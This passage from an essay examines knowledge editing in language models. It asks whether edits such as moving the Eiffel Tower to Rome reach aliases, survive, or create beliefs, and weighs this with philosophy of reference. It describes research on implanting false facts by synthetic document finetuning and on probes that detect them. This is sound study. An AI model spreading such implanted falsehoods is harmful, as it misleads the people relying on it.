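Nishida and colleagues then tested whether a model learns about each name separately, and their results suggest that models share some information between names. The total frequency of all a subject's names in the training text predicted accuracy even after controlling for the frequency of the name in the question, which would not be expected if each name were learned separately. For Pythia-12B and less common names, this partial correlation was 0.146, compared with 0.064 for the name's own frequency after controlling for the total. Both correlations are small. The sharing is also incomplete, and Pythia-12B was only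 modestly accurate when asked directly whether two names belonged to the same entity.

An edit may therefore fail to reach an alias because the model had not fully linked the two names before the edit. A fair test has to check that the model gave the same answers for both names beforehand, preferably about several facts and not only the edited one.

### Edits in another language

Translations are a harder test than most aliases because the two names may share no letters. Qin and colleagues used Baichuan, a model trained on Chinese and English. They edited facts in one language and asked about them in the other, and few of the edits carried over. GradSim, their measure of how closely two facts' gradients align, was also near zero between the Chinese and English versions of a fact.

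This fits the result for "fromage", but it doesn't show that the model represents the tower separately in English and Chinese. Gradients depend on the whole question and answer, including the words for the relation and the object, so two sentences could depend on mostly different weights even if the model represented their subject in the same way.

### What decides which names an edit reaches

For ROME, the update formula shows how much of an edit another name receives. If $k_*$ is the key for the edited name and $k$ is any other key, the edited matrix returns

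$$\hat{W}k = Wk + s(k)\,(v_* - Wk_*), \qquad s(k) = \frac{k^T C^{-1} k_*}{k_*^T C^{-1} k_*}.$$

The edited name has $s = 1$ and gets the whole change, while a name with $s = 0$ gets none. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the third Parisian landmark's value moved most of the way to Rome because it had $s = 0.8$. Whether two names refer to the same entity affects the result only to the extent that training has given such names similar keys.

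In *Keys to Robust Edits*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured this kind of similarity in LLaMA-2, scaled so that the original key scores 1. Rephrasing a subject's name usually brought the score below 0.4, and sometimes down to the level of a random key. In one of their examples, an edit places Slovenia in Antarctica, but it no longer works when the prompt uses the name "Republic of Slovenia".

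Across the test set, ROME edits succeeded 100 percent of the time with the original name and 61.0 percent with a rephrased one. Success was still 89.8 percent when the researchers added long unrelated text to the prompt, so the name mattered more than the text around it. Success fell to 13.0 percent when they shuffled the name's tokens, but a scrambled name arguably doesn't refer to anything, so an edit need not apply to it.

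The 61 percent is well below the RippleEdits aliasing scores. One likely reason is that GPT-4o-mini generated the rephrasings, and the researchers don't seem to have required that LLaMA-2 already connect each one with the old fact. Their standard for success was also stricter, because the new object had to be the most probable answer, whereas RippleEdits accepts it anywhere in the next 20 tokens.

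Keys can also be too similar. Yan and colleagues searched about 80 million tokens of text for keys close to those of well-known subjects. The closest unrelated match for Michael Jordan was a passage about career assists ending in "Kobe", evidently Kobe Bryant, and for the BMW Z3 it was a passage ending in "Toyota Celica". According to their analysis, an edit to Jordan would tend to affect Bryant too, though this part of the study measured keys, not an edited model's answers.

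ROME edits affect any text that produces a key similar to the edited one. This can include text about a different basketball player and exclude text that uses another name for the same country, so the edits don't strictly follow either the entity or its name.

### When the old fact comes back

Even a prompt with the original name doesn't always produce the new fact. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to an ordinary prompt but returns to the old one when certain text comes first. In their example, a model edited to replace Joe Biden with Donald Trump as president completed "The President of the United States is" with Trump, but went back to Biden when the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" preceded the prompt.

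The researchers also tried prompts that repeated the old answer or opened with a Wikipedia summary of it. With the summary, LLaMA3 (8 billion parameters) returned to the old answer in 72.5 percent of cases after editing with AlphaEdit and 55.0 percent after editing with ROME. These figures overstate how common the problem is, because the researchers had selected test cases that showed it. Opening with a summary of Paris might also make the word "Paris" more likely without reviving any stored fact about the Eiffel Tower.

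The researchers traced where the old answer came from inside the models. In the earlier layers, the hidden state at the end of the subject's name still favoured the new answer over the old one, although the added text weakened this preference. The old answer overtook the new one in later layers, at the last token of the prompt, where certain attention heads introduced it. Interventions on these heads supported the view that they help cause the old answer to return. So a model can retrieve a value that still favours the new fact when it processes the name, and later layers can then override that value.

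### Undoing an edit

If the old fact survives an edit, it should be possible to get it back. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, did this without knowing what the edit was or having the original weights. They wrote the edited matrix as a sum of simple pieces, ordered by size:

$$W' = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \sigma_i u_i v_i^T, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$$

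Each piece is a column times a row, like a ROME update. The number $\sigma_i$ gives its size, and $r$ is the number of pieces. The researchers guessed that the edit would be among the largest pieces, because it must outweigh the old fact, so they removed the largest few. On GPT-2 XL, removing only the largest piece restored the model's original answer in 87 percent of cases, and removing 11 did so in 94.5 percent. The best results were 80 percent for GPT-J and LLaMA3 and 63 percent for Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters).

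After training on other edited matrices, a model could identify the new object an edit had inserted, using only the edited weights, with up to 99 percent accuracy.

Recovering the old answer is not very surprising, since ROME edits a matrix by adding one piece to it, and subtracting exactly that piece would restore the original model. But the recovery shows that a ROME edit leaves "Paris" stored when it adds "Rome". Yan and colleagues describe the edit as a patch, a new value that counteracts the old ones without removing them. A prompt that doesn't activate the patch can still produce the old answer.

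Caddeo, Sanguinetti and Atzori (2026), in *On Reversibility as Language Model Behavioral Property in Parametric Knowledge Editing*, edited GPT-2 XL and GPT-J and then reverted the edits. The models mostly returned to their earlier behaviour, apart from rare collapses with ROME. This is weaker evidence about storage than about behaviour, because a second edit could make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Paris again even if the first had erased every trace of that fact.

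### Two towers in the model, or one that the edit partly misses

One explanation for these results is that the model has two representations of the tower. The name activates one, which now places the tower in Rome, while questions about Paris or Gustave Eiffel's work activate the other, which the edit did not change. Both could still represent the same tower, just as a person can have separate ideas of Prince and Prince Roger Nelson without realising that they are about the same man.

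The other explanation is that the model has one representation of the entity, and the edit reaches it only by some routes. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes whether a reverse fact is available in a model from whether an edit fitted to one key can be reached from the reverse question. As a remedy, it proposes installing keys from both sides of the statement. It also lists "entity fragmentation" among the explanations others have offered for reversal failures, which sounds closer to two representations.

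The second explanation seems better for ROME because it assumes so little. The edit takes effect when the model produces the edited key, and a prompt that starts from Paris doesn't produce that key before the answer. ROME would fail on such prompts even if the model had fully unified its knowledge of the tower, so those failures aren't evidence for a second representation. Yan and colleagues also trained a small added module to move the keys of a subject's other names towards the edited key. Success with rephrased names then rose from 61.0 to 88.0 percent, and from 62.6 to 75.5 percent for rephrasings the module hadn't seen. The rest of the model can evidently use the new value once another name leads to it.

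However, this doesn't establish that there was a single representation to begin with. Pythia-12B has trouble telling that two names belong to one entity, which suggests that models connect some names only loosely. Whether an edit spreads depends partly on the editor and partly on how the model encodes its knowledge. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, trained language models on a dataset of relational facts. Some of the models developed a bilinear representation, in which a relation works roughly like a matrix linking two entities' vectors. Edits to these models carried over to the reverse fact, while edits to models without that structure did not.

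Three further experiments would help to separate the explanations:

- **Editing through the description.** Researchers could change a fact using "the founder of Amazon" and then ask about Jeff Bezos. With two representations, each route should have its own consistent set of answers, and an edit made through one should leave the other alone.
- **Moving hidden states.** A model might work out whom "the founder of Amazon" describes only after the layer that ROME edited, which would be too late for the edit to apply. Researchers could copy the hidden state from a later layer, insert it below the edited layer and let the model continue. If the edited answer then appeared, the description would have led to the same representation by a slower route.
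- **Teaching a new fact without ROME.** An invented fact about the tower, taught through ordinary training text that uses only one of its names, wouldn't depend on a single key. If the model could then give it under every other name and description, the gaps after a ROME edit would be the editor's fault. If the fact stayed with the one name, two representations would become more plausible.

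## Whether an edited model believes something about the original entity

If we say that an edited model misdescribes the tower in Paris, we assume that the edit gave it a false belief about that tower. This requires the model to have beliefs, or at least states that work like them. If the edit only changed which words tend to follow "Eiffel Tower", it may not have given the model a belief about the tower in Paris or any other tower.

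### How much a believer has to know

Stich (1983), in *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*, describes Mrs. T, who as a young woman was shocked by the assassination of President William McKinley in 1901. In her sixties, she would still recount it and explain its effect on the politics of the day. Then her memory failed. Some weeks before her death, she could still answer "McKinley was assassinated" when asked what had happened to him, but she couldn't say whether he was alive or dead, what an assassination was, or what dying was.

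Almost everyone Stich asked said that Mrs. T did not believe McKinley was assassinated. Stich uses the case to argue against the theory that a belief is a sentence stored in the head, identified by how it would interact with other stored sentences. On that theory Mrs. T kept her belief, because the sentence would lead to all the usual conclusions if her other memories came back. Stich concludes that, in the ordinary sense of belief, what a person believes also depends on which other beliefs they actually have.

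Another of Stich's cases is closer to a knowledge edit, because the sentence comes from outside, whereas Mrs. T had once understood hers. A man called Paul somehow acquires a single sentence from the science of the far future, stating that hydrogen atoms are "negentropy flowers". He sometimes says it aloud but has none of the theory behind it, and Stich thinks it hardly counts as a belief.

Donald Davidson reaches a similar view in "Rational Animals", a 1982 essay reprinted in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective* (2001). A dog chases a cat towards an oak, the cat swerves up a maple, and the dog barks at the oak. It seems natural to say the dog believes the cat went up the oak, which is also the oldest tree in sight, but Davidson can't see how anyone would tell whether the dog believes the cat went up the oldest tree in sight. To believe something about a tree, Davidson argues, the dog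 would need many general beliefs, such as that trees grow and need water, and many true beliefs about this cat and this tree. There is no fixed list of these beliefs, so lacking any one of them doesn't rule out a belief about the tree.

Davidson doesn't require a believer to be consistent. A creature can have beliefs however confused or contradictory they are, as long as its errors stand out against a background of truth. (Davidson also holds that beliefs require desires, intentions and a language, and the essay leaves open whether a computer could qualify.)

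### Mrs. T and the edited model

Mrs. T had lost the concept of assassination, but an edited GPT-J still writes fluently about towers, cities and trains. If a model can have general beliefs of the kind Davidson describes, this one has probably kept them. It is more likely to have lost particular facts about the tower, since editing methods that change the weights often corrupt more than half of the other facts tested about the subject. Mrs. T knew, or had once known, whom she was talking about, but not what had happened to him. The edited model is closer to the reverse, with plenty of information about being in Rome but perhaps not much about the thing it places there.

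When an edit preserves unrelated facts about the subject but doesn't update the facts that should change with it, the model resembles a person with inconsistent beliefs more than it resembles Mrs. T.

An obvious objection is that people also accept claims without working out their consequences. Stich notes that most literate Americans will affirm "E = mc²" although the belief is connected to almost nothing else they think. Hase and colleagues point out that someone who makes one puzzling observation doesn't work out everything that follows from it, and that this is rational because thinking takes time and effort.

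The objection works better for remote consequences than for near ones. Getting from "Rome" to "Italy" takes no research. A person who said the tower was in Rome and then said it was in France would probably notice the conflict once someone pointed it out, and would give up one of the claims. If a model kept producing both, it would be harder to credit it with either belief.

Stich's cases also suggest that belief can be a matter of degree. When his eight-year-old son says that E = mc², Stich is strongly inclined to think that the boy's belief is not the same as a physicist's. People tend to answer "yes and no" when asked whether two people with partly different views of hydrogen share a belief about why the *Hindenburg* exploded. For many edited models, "yes and no" may also be the right answer to whether they believe something about the original entity.

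Having enough surrounding beliefs still doesn't determine what a belief is about. Stich imagines Tom, who remembers a few facts about President Eisenhower and knows him only as "Ike". Dick, a Victorian, remembers the same facts about the politician Reginald Angell-James, also known as "Ike". Most people Stich asked said that Tom and Dick have different beliefs, because the beliefs are about different men. So a model could pass every test of belief, and it could still be unclear which tower the belief is about.

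### Testing how deeply a model believes something

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) measures "belief depth", the degree to which an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in ordinary training. It tests whether the model uses the fact in related tasks (generality), whether it sticks to the fact when challenged (robustness), and whether its hidden states for the fact resemble those for true statements.

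Researchers implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. Some were plausible recent events, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries. Others were subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete repairing itself with methane from the air. The "egregious" ones, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, contradicted basic knowledge.

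The researchers compared three methods. For prompting, they had Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet write 20 persuasive system prompts (instructions that precede a conversation) and used the most effective one. For AlphaEdit, they broke each fact into single-sentence claims and edited those into the model's weights. For synthetic document finetuning (SDF), they had a language model write articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat the fact as true, then trained the target model on them. They used 40,000 documents per fact, about 20 million tokens, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Generating the documents cost about $80 per fact.

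One false fact was that cakes bake at 450 °F, not 350 °F. To test generality, the researchers had the model write code for a smart oven, answer questions about safety in commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Models usually relied on the false fact after prompting or SDF, except in practical tasks involving egregiously false facts. Models edited with AlphaEdit mostly didn't rely on the false fact.

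When the researchers told the model that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from first principles, its belief in the claim fell only slightly after synthetic document finetuning (SDF) but substantially after prompting. Prompted models also often gave up the claim during a four-turn debate with another model, while SDF models usually kept to it and often argued back. Longer reasoning made little difference. In a test on Qwen3-32B, the model switched sides partway through its reasoning in at most 10 percent of cases.

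The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's hidden states, to separate true from false statements on other topics. After both prompting and SDF, the probe usually classified the implanted claim as true and the original fact as false. Since prompted models drop the claim easily, passing this test can't be enough for belief.

A stricter probe was trained to detect the implanted falsehoods themselves in an 8-billion-parameter model with 20 false and 20 true facts implanted. It detected most of the falsehoods, but with SDF it missed every false event dated after the model's training data ended and three of the five dated before.

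SDF was least reliable on egregious false facts. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but when the researchers asked it to criticise a text that stated the law, it correctly identified the law as false. The probability that the unedited model assigned to a false claim was a fairly good predictor of how well SDF would implant it, with $r^2$ near 0.6 on most measures. Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the standard example of a knowledge edit, would probably count as egregious because the tower's location is so well known, so it may be one of the hardest edits to turn into a belief.

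Two features of the study limit what it shows about the tower. AlphaEdit is built for triples, and many of the claims didn't fit that form, such as one about the margin of a 2022 abortion vote in Kansas. Its poor results might not carry over to a simple change of city, although its ripple results on simple edits are also poor. The researchers also had Claude 4 Sonnet judge whether each answer better fitted the true fact or the false one, and they discarded ambiguous answers. One would expect ambiguous answers if a name had stopped denoting anything definite.

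### Supplying the story along with the fact

For each fact, Slocum and colleagues wrote a "universe context", several paragraphs about a world in which the fact is true, with background, supporting reasons and consequences. This settles many ripple questions in advance. For example, if gravity followed an inverse cube law, the length of the year might change or something might keep it the same, and the context can specify which, whereas a bare triple doesn't. A universe context for the Eiffel Tower could specify when a crew moved it to Rome and what now stands on the Champ de Mars.

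A universe context also supplies some of the surrounding beliefs that Mrs. T lacked, which makes generality harder to interpret. One implanted fact was that traders unconsciously favour prices at certain ratios from the Fibonacci sequence. Its context includes a researcher named Elena Marconi and a hedge fund that improved its predictions by 23 percent. When a user asked whether a finance degree should include psychology courses, the SDF model recommended them and cited both Marconi and the 23 percent. The model did more than repeat a sentence, since it applied the story to a new question, but it hadn't worked out those details itself.

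Other results suggest that SDF teaches models more than scripted answers. Training a model on the false law of gravity changed its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Models trained only on paraphrases of the universe context did about as well on direct questions as models trained on varied documents, but much worse on indirect ones.

The SDF training documents were all in English, but the models gave the false answers just as often when asked in Spanish, Russian, Arabic or Korean. In the informal ROME test, however, editing "cheese" had no effect on "fromage". This is some evidence that ROME itself causes its edits to apply to one name for a thing but not another, although prompting carried over to other languages as well as SDF did.

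### Facts about things and facts about particular things

Most of the 24 facts concern events or regularities. Changing the temperature at which cakes bake, for example, could not change the identity of any particular thing. One fact concerns the well-known golfer Dustin Johnson, who in the false version turned down a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022. But this changes only one episode in his life, and nobody would doubt that he was still Johnson. The tests also concentrate on the implanted fact and its consequences, while evidence about identity would come from the subject's other attributes.

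Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, come somewhat closer to the question of entities. They wanted one model that would believe any fact placed in a special tag in its prompt, so they finetuned Qwen3-8B on documents about false facts, each preceded by the fact it was about. They then tested how often the model acted on new facts without citing the prompt. On simple questions, this rate rose from 9 percent for the original model to 65 percent after training on 100 facts and 86 percent after 10,000. The model gave up its new claims under pressure more easily than models trained by ordinary synthetic document finetuning (SDF).

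The researchers also checked whether training had damaged the models' ability to tell real things from invented ones. They gave each model the text "Is *e* real or fictional? It is", with a name in place of *e*, and measured the probability $p(e)$ of "real" over "fictional". The score is

$$\text{separation} = \overline{p}_{\text{real}} - \overline{p}_{\text{fictional}},$$

the average for 24 real entities minus the average for 24 fictional ones, so 1 is perfect and 0 means that the model can't tell them apart. The model trained on many facts kept most of this ability, but models trained by ordinary SDF on a single fact lost it.

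This is a reason for caution about SDF. A model might come to believe deeply that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome while getting worse at telling real towers from made-up ones. But the test doesn't show which real thing a name refers to. A model could rate the Eiffel Tower as real and still have confused it with another tower.

### Belief or pretence

A model could give all the expected answers by playing a character who believes the implanted fact. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, a post on the Alignment Forum, suggests that language models have "belief-like behavioral tendencies" rather than crisp, easily checked beliefs. According to the post, current measures can't distinguish a model that believes something from one that role-plays believing it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) makes a similar point about synthetic document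 finetuning (SDF), and adds that finding out whether it has worked is the same problem as finding out what an ordinary model believes.

Slocum and colleagues have some evidence that SDF models are not merely pretending to believe false facts. When they prompted a model to pretend that a false fact was true, it did well on direct questions but, unlike the SDF models, did poorly when told to scrutinise its reasoning. They also trained a model on conversations in which a system prompt called the facts false and told the model to pretend otherwise. When they removed that prompt, the model no longer acted on the facts. Pretending and SDF therefore had different effects in these tests, but a model that had learned to stay in character under questioning would still pass them.

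An edited model might also treat the tower's new location as a supposition, which is something between belief and pretence. If names are rigid, the supposition would be about the tower in Paris without being a false belief about it. The researchers found that their stricter probe relied on some features that respond to hypothetical scenarios, which suggests that a model may represent implanted facts somewhat as it represents suppositions. The evidence is thin, since the probe may partly have detected the style of the synthetic documents, which use more words of surprise than ordinary web text.

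### Whose belief the edit changes

Hase and colleagues ask whether a language model is more like an agent, a simulator of agents, or a database. The "misdescribed tower" answer looks different in each case.

If the model is an agent, it has beliefs of its own, and the edit gives it a false one. The main support for this view is that training on human feedback rewards truthful and consistent answers. Some philosophers argue that such training is enough for a model to have beliefs, although models' answers are still much less coherent than people's.

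A simulator, by contrast, has learned from many authors and imitates whichever one the prompt suggests, so any beliefs belong to the characters it plays. An edit alone doesn't specify whose belief should change. A prompt about the Eiffel Tower might elicit a character who thinks it is in Rome, while a prompt about Paris elicits one who thinks it is still in Paris. The model would then be playing two characters who disagree, perhaps about the same tower, rather than being one confused believer. This could explain why an edit doesn't change the answers to some prompts, but not why a model gives "New York" as the tower's colour, since no sensible character would believe that.

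A database has no beliefs and doesn't aim to be truthful. If it contains a contradiction, the people who built it are responsible. If a model is like a database, an edit to it would be like a misprint in an almanac. The misprint could still be a false statement about the Eiffel Tower, because the people who write and read almanacs use the name for that tower. So if a name can refer without relying on the speaker's own beliefs, the "misdescribed tower" answer doesn't require the model to believe anything.

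Hase and colleagues think nobody knows how far current models fit each description. When an edit fails to spread, a ripple score alone doesn't show whether the fault lies with the editor, with the model's ability to keep its beliefs consistent, or with the assumption that the model aims at consistent beliefs instead of reproducing its training text.

Even if a model has beliefs, it might not revise them when someone edits it. Hase and colleagues observe that a few training steps that make one answer more probable look like ordinary next-word prediction, which has little to do with weighing new evidence. They also cite signs that models sometimes learn more from reliable sources, but Slocum and colleagues found that it made no difference whether their documents cited credible institutions, invented ones or none. Labelling every document as false weakened only the egregious beliefs. A person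 who came to believe 40,000 documents marked as false would not be revising beliefs in any ordinary sense.

An edit may also change one expression of a model's confidence without changing another. In an example from Hase and colleagues, a model can express 80 percent confidence by giving an answer a probability of 80 percent, or by writing that it is 80 percent sure of the answer. Raising the probability of "Rome" to 95 percent needn't change the confidence the model states in writing.

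The case for belief is weakest for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the models used for most of the early editing results, because neither was trained on human feedback. When GPT-J's output tells a traveller to go to Rome, the model may be continuing a travel guide rather than expressing a belief of its own.

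## What the edit does to reference if a name stands for a cluster of descriptions

In "Proper Names" (1958), John Searle asks whether a name has any logical connection with the characteristics of the thing it refers to. He answers "yes, in a loose sort of way", as quoted in *Searle on Analyticity, Necessity* (2012). People who use the name "Aristotle" presuppose various descriptions of him, such as that he taught Alexander the Great. Any one of these descriptions could be false of him, but not all of them.

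Kripke rejects this view in *Naming and Necessity*, but first states it precisely enough to apply. A speaker believes that the bearer of a name has certain properties. If exactly one object has most of them, or most of them by weight, the name refers to that object. If no single object does, the name doesn't refer. Kripke compares the properties to the members of a corporation, some of whom hold more stock than others and some only non-voting stock.

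Let $\varphi_1, \dots, \varphi_n$ be the properties, with weights $w_i$ that add up to 1. An object $y$ then has the score

$$S(y) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,[\varphi_i(y)],$$

where $[\varphi_i(y)]$ is 1 if $y$ really has the property and 0 if it doesn't. On the simplest version of the rule, the name refers to $y$ if $S(y)$ is more than one half and nothing else scores as high.

Kripke distinguishes two versions of the theory. On the stronger version, the cluster gives the meaning of the name, so any change to an important description would change what "Eiffel Tower" means. On the weaker version, the cluster only determines what the name refers to. The discussion here uses the weaker version, which is enough to raise the question about the edited tower.

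### Scoring the Eiffel Tower

An edit changes the list of properties that the model associates with the name, but it doesn't change the iron tower in Paris. The tower's score falls when a property on the new list is false of it. The weights below are invented for illustration. Each column shows how much weight belongs to properties that are still true of the real tower after a different kind of edit.

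| Description | Weight | Only the city changes | The tower moved | It was always in Rome | The city changes, and the edit spoils the builder and height |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel's company built it | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Built for the 1889 Exposition | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| In Paris | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Iron lattice form | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
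| Height | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Landmark of France | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| **True of the real tower** | **1.00** | **0.80** | **0.70** | **0.50** | **0.45** |

If a model changes only the city, its name for the tower still refers to the one in Paris, and the model has one false belief about it. The name still refers to the Paris tower, though by a smaller majority of the weighted descriptions, if the model concludes that the tower has moved and no longer calls it a landmark of France. If the model concludes that the tower was always in Rome and had nothing to do with the Exposition in Paris, the real tower fits descriptions that carry exactly half the total weight, which is not a majority.

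That last score applies if the model replaces its belief about the Exposition with a false one, for instance that Eiffel's company built the tower for a fair in Rome. If the model just stops associating the tower with any fair, one fewer property counts toward the vote. The real tower then has 0.50 out of a remaining 0.80, or 62.5 percent, and keeps its majority. So whether the name still refers to the real tower can depend on whether the model gives a wrong answer or outputs "unknown", although RippleEdits counts both as failures.

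### Why a failed ripple can preserve reference

On the cluster theory, an edit that spreads well is more likely to break reference than one that spreads badly. Most consequences of a false location are also false of the real tower, so a model that infers them loses one true description after another. A model that outputs "Rome" and changes nothing else keeps 0.80 of the cluster.

The cluster theory reverses the usual way of scoring an editor. Suppose an edited model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome but still calls it a landmark of France. A ripple test would probably mark the second answer wrong, but on the cluster theory that answer helps the name keep referring to the tower in Paris.

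Only one kind of failure helps, though, because losing facts that should have stayed the same does as much harm as a thorough revision, and more in the case shown in the last column of the table. Editors that change the model's weights often spoil more than half of the facts that should stay. If an edit changed the tower's city and spoiled half the weight of the remaining descriptions, the tower would be left with 0.40. An average over all the ripple questions is therefore very weak evidence about reference.

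The theory also has an awkward consequence for synthetic document finetuning, which produced the deepest apparent beliefs in the tests by Slocum and colleagues. The better a model learned the story of the tower's move, the weaker the case would be that the story was about the tower in Paris. Thousands of documents about the move would add new properties to the cluster, such as the year of the move, the firm that did the work, and the Roman square where the tower now stands. All of these are false of the real tower. If they took 0.30 of the total weight and the older descriptions shrank in proportion, the moved tower's 0.70 would become 0.70 × 0.70, or 0.49.

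That may be a reason to doubt the cluster theory rather than a finding about finetuning. Most of us would say that a person who read and believed all those documents had been badly misled about the Eiffel Tower. Kripke's argument that causal chains fix reference starts from intuitions like this one.

### What else the name could denote

A name that loses its referent does not automatically gain another. Kripke points out that if someone's beliefs about Walter Scott are much more nearly true of Salvador Dalí, then on the cluster theory that person's name "Scott" refers to Dalí. The edited descriptions of the Eiffel Tower have no such alternative referent, because no real tower is in Rome, has an iron lattice form and is the work of Eiffel's company. The Colosseum is in Rome and is a landmark of Italy, but that gives it only 0.30 on the new list, well below the real tower's lowest score in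 the table.

Whether the name still refers to the tower depends on how strict the rule is. Kripke notes that Peter Strawson's version requires only a sufficient plurality. On that version a score of 0.50 might be enough, since the real tower still has the most votes. If the rule requires a majority, the name refers to nothing. The model's sentence "The Eiffel Tower exists" would then not be true, even though the tower stands in Paris, because on the cluster theory a name's bearer exists only if something satisfies enough of the descriptions.

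A cluster theorist who accepts fictional objects could also say that the name denotes an imagined tower, which has all the properties on the list because the model's text gives them to it. This requires an extra claim about fiction, because under the voting rule alone the name refers either to the real tower or to nothing.

An edit is more likely to change what "Eiffel Tower" refers to if the new city, unlike Rome, has a similar tower. Liu and colleagues used an edit that places the Eiffel Tower in Tokyo, where Tokyo Tower is a lattice tower modelled on the one in Paris and only about 3 metres taller. Suppose the edited model represents the Eiffel Tower as a landmark of Japan that was always in Tokyo and was built for some local fair. The tower in Paris again scores 0.50. Tokyo Tower scores 0.55: 0.20 for the city, 0.10 for being a landmark of Japan, 0.15 for its form if steel counts as iron,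 and 0.10 for its height if a 3-metre difference is allowed. The model's name "Eiffel Tower" would then refer to Tokyo Tower. If the height has to be exact, Tokyo Tower scores only 0.45 and the name still refers to the tower in Paris. It is hard to believe that what a name refers to could depend on a 3-metre difference in height.

### Who sets the weights

Kripke says that a cluster theory has to specify how properties are weighted, and is somewhat surprised that Strawson seems to weight them all equally. Equal weights would make little difference here. With six descriptions weighted at one sixth each, the real tower keeps 0.83 of the total weight if only the city changes, 0.67 if the tower moved, and 0.50 if it was always in Rome.

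Other weightings change the verdict. A tourist might care mostly about the tower's location and appearance, and put 0.40 on Paris, 0.25 on being a landmark of France, 0.20 on the form and 0.05 on each of the other three. For the tourist, changing the city leaves 0.60, and moving the tower leaves 0.35 because it also loses the weight on being a landmark of France. For an engineer who put most of the weight on the builder and the form, the move would lower the total only a little. The edit and the model's answers could be the same for both people.

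The threshold is as unsettled as the weights. Wittgenstein, whom Kripke quotes, suggests that "Moses" might stand for whoever did "a good deal" of what the Bible reports, and then asks how much that is. If the threshold were three quarters, a tower that moved to Rome would fall short, because the descriptions it still satisfies have a total weight of 0.70.

The probability that the model assigns to each attribute after the tower's name is a poor measure of that description's weight, because a description can be highly probable without helping to identify the tower. A model may assign a higher probability to the Eiffel Tower being tall than to Eiffel's company having built it, although many towers are tall.

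A better method might go from descriptions to names. Researchers could describe an unnamed tower with a mixture of true and altered attributes, such as an iron lattice tower in Rome built by Eiffel's company, and record how often the model calls it the Eiffel Tower. A regression over many such mixtures would estimate how much each attribute contributes to the choice of name. No experiment covered here has done this. One weakness is that a phrase can predict a name merely because the two often occur together in training text. The estimates might also miss the edit, because ROME edits seldom affect prompts that start from a description.

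Kripke also requires that the properties in the vote not depend on reference in a way that nobody can eliminate. This condition bears on language models in particular because it excludes the description "the thing called the Eiffel Tower", which is the only one that no edit of this kind disturbs. Without the condition, that description could fix what the name refers to, even though it tells us nothing about what the thing is.

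"In Paris" is less obviously circular, but it contains another name. If the model's "Paris" refers to whatever fits a second cluster, and that cluster includes "the city with the Eiffel Tower", then what each name refers to depends partly on the other. People can sometimes escape such a circle by pointing at something, but a model trained only on text has only more descriptions. This is a problem for a cluster theory of any language model's words, whether or not the model has been edited.

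One way to avoid this problem is to stop treating the model as a lone speaker. Strawson pools the beliefs of several speakers before working out which object fits most of them. If the pool includes everyone who uses the name "Eiffel Tower", one edited model has almost no influence on the result, and the name in its text still refers to the tower in Paris. But ripple tests on that model then provide no evidence about reference, since almost none of the pooled beliefs are its own.

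### Whether contradictory answers form one cluster

The voting rule starts from what a speaker believes, but edited models often produce answers that no one could believe together. If a model outputs "Rome" when the prompt names the tower and "Paris" when the prompt starts from the city, there are at least two ways to count those answers.

If the answers belong to a single cluster, the weight for location might be split between the two cities. The real tower then gets 0.10 for location and, if nothing else has changed, 0.90 overall. The theory allows a contradictory cluster because an object doesn't need to satisfy every description in it.

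If instead each kind of prompt draws on its own cluster, there are two votes. The tower in Paris wins the first with 0.80 and the second with 1.00. So even if an edited model has two separate representations of the tower, both can denote the same thing. Strawson's example of speakers whose beliefs about Socrates divide evenly between two men doesn't apply here, because it needs two real men and there is no second tower in Rome.

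Some answers probably shouldn't count in the vote at all. If a model gives "New York" as the tower's colour, that is hard to treat as a false belief, and an answer that isn't a belief doesn't count against the real tower. The disordered profiles that weight-changing editors often produce may therefore damage reference less than their scores suggest. This depends on how many of the wrong answers are nonsense rather than plausible falsehoods, such as a different builder, and the published averages don't separate the two.

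### Exchanging attributes one by one

A single edit to the tower's location leaves most of the cluster unchanged. To find the point at which the name would stop referring to the tower, a researcher would have to keep making edits. *Identity through Possible Worlds* (Chisholm, 1967) describes a suitable procedure, though for a different purpose.

Chisholm starts with the biblical Adam, who lived for 930 years, and Noah, who lived for 950. In a slightly different possible world, Adam lives for 931 years and Noah for 949, and everything else is adjusted to fit, so that Eve, for example, is married to a man who lives for 931 years. It seems reasonable to say that these are still Adam and Noah. In the next world they live for 932 and 948 years, and so on until they have exchanged ages. Then they exchange the first letters of their names, then the second, then the fourth, since the third letters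 are already the same. After enough steps there is a world that seems exactly like ours, except that Adam and Noah have switched places.

Identity is transitive (if $a = b$ and $b = c$, then $a = c$), so if each step preserves identity, the whole series does too. Yet nothing seems to distinguish the final world from the actual one. Chisholm asks whether God could have had a sufficient reason for creating one of them rather than the other.

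The corresponding experiment would swap the attributes of two landmarks in a model, one edit at a time. The Colosseum is a convenient second landmark because it differs from the Eiffel Tower on all six descriptions. With the weights used above, the possible referents of the model's name "Eiffel Tower" would score as follows.

| Attributes exchanged so far | Eiffel Tower | Colosseum |
|---|---|---|
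| None | 1.00 | 0 |
| City | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| And the country it is a landmark of | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| And height | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| And form | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| And builder | 0.20 | 0.80 |
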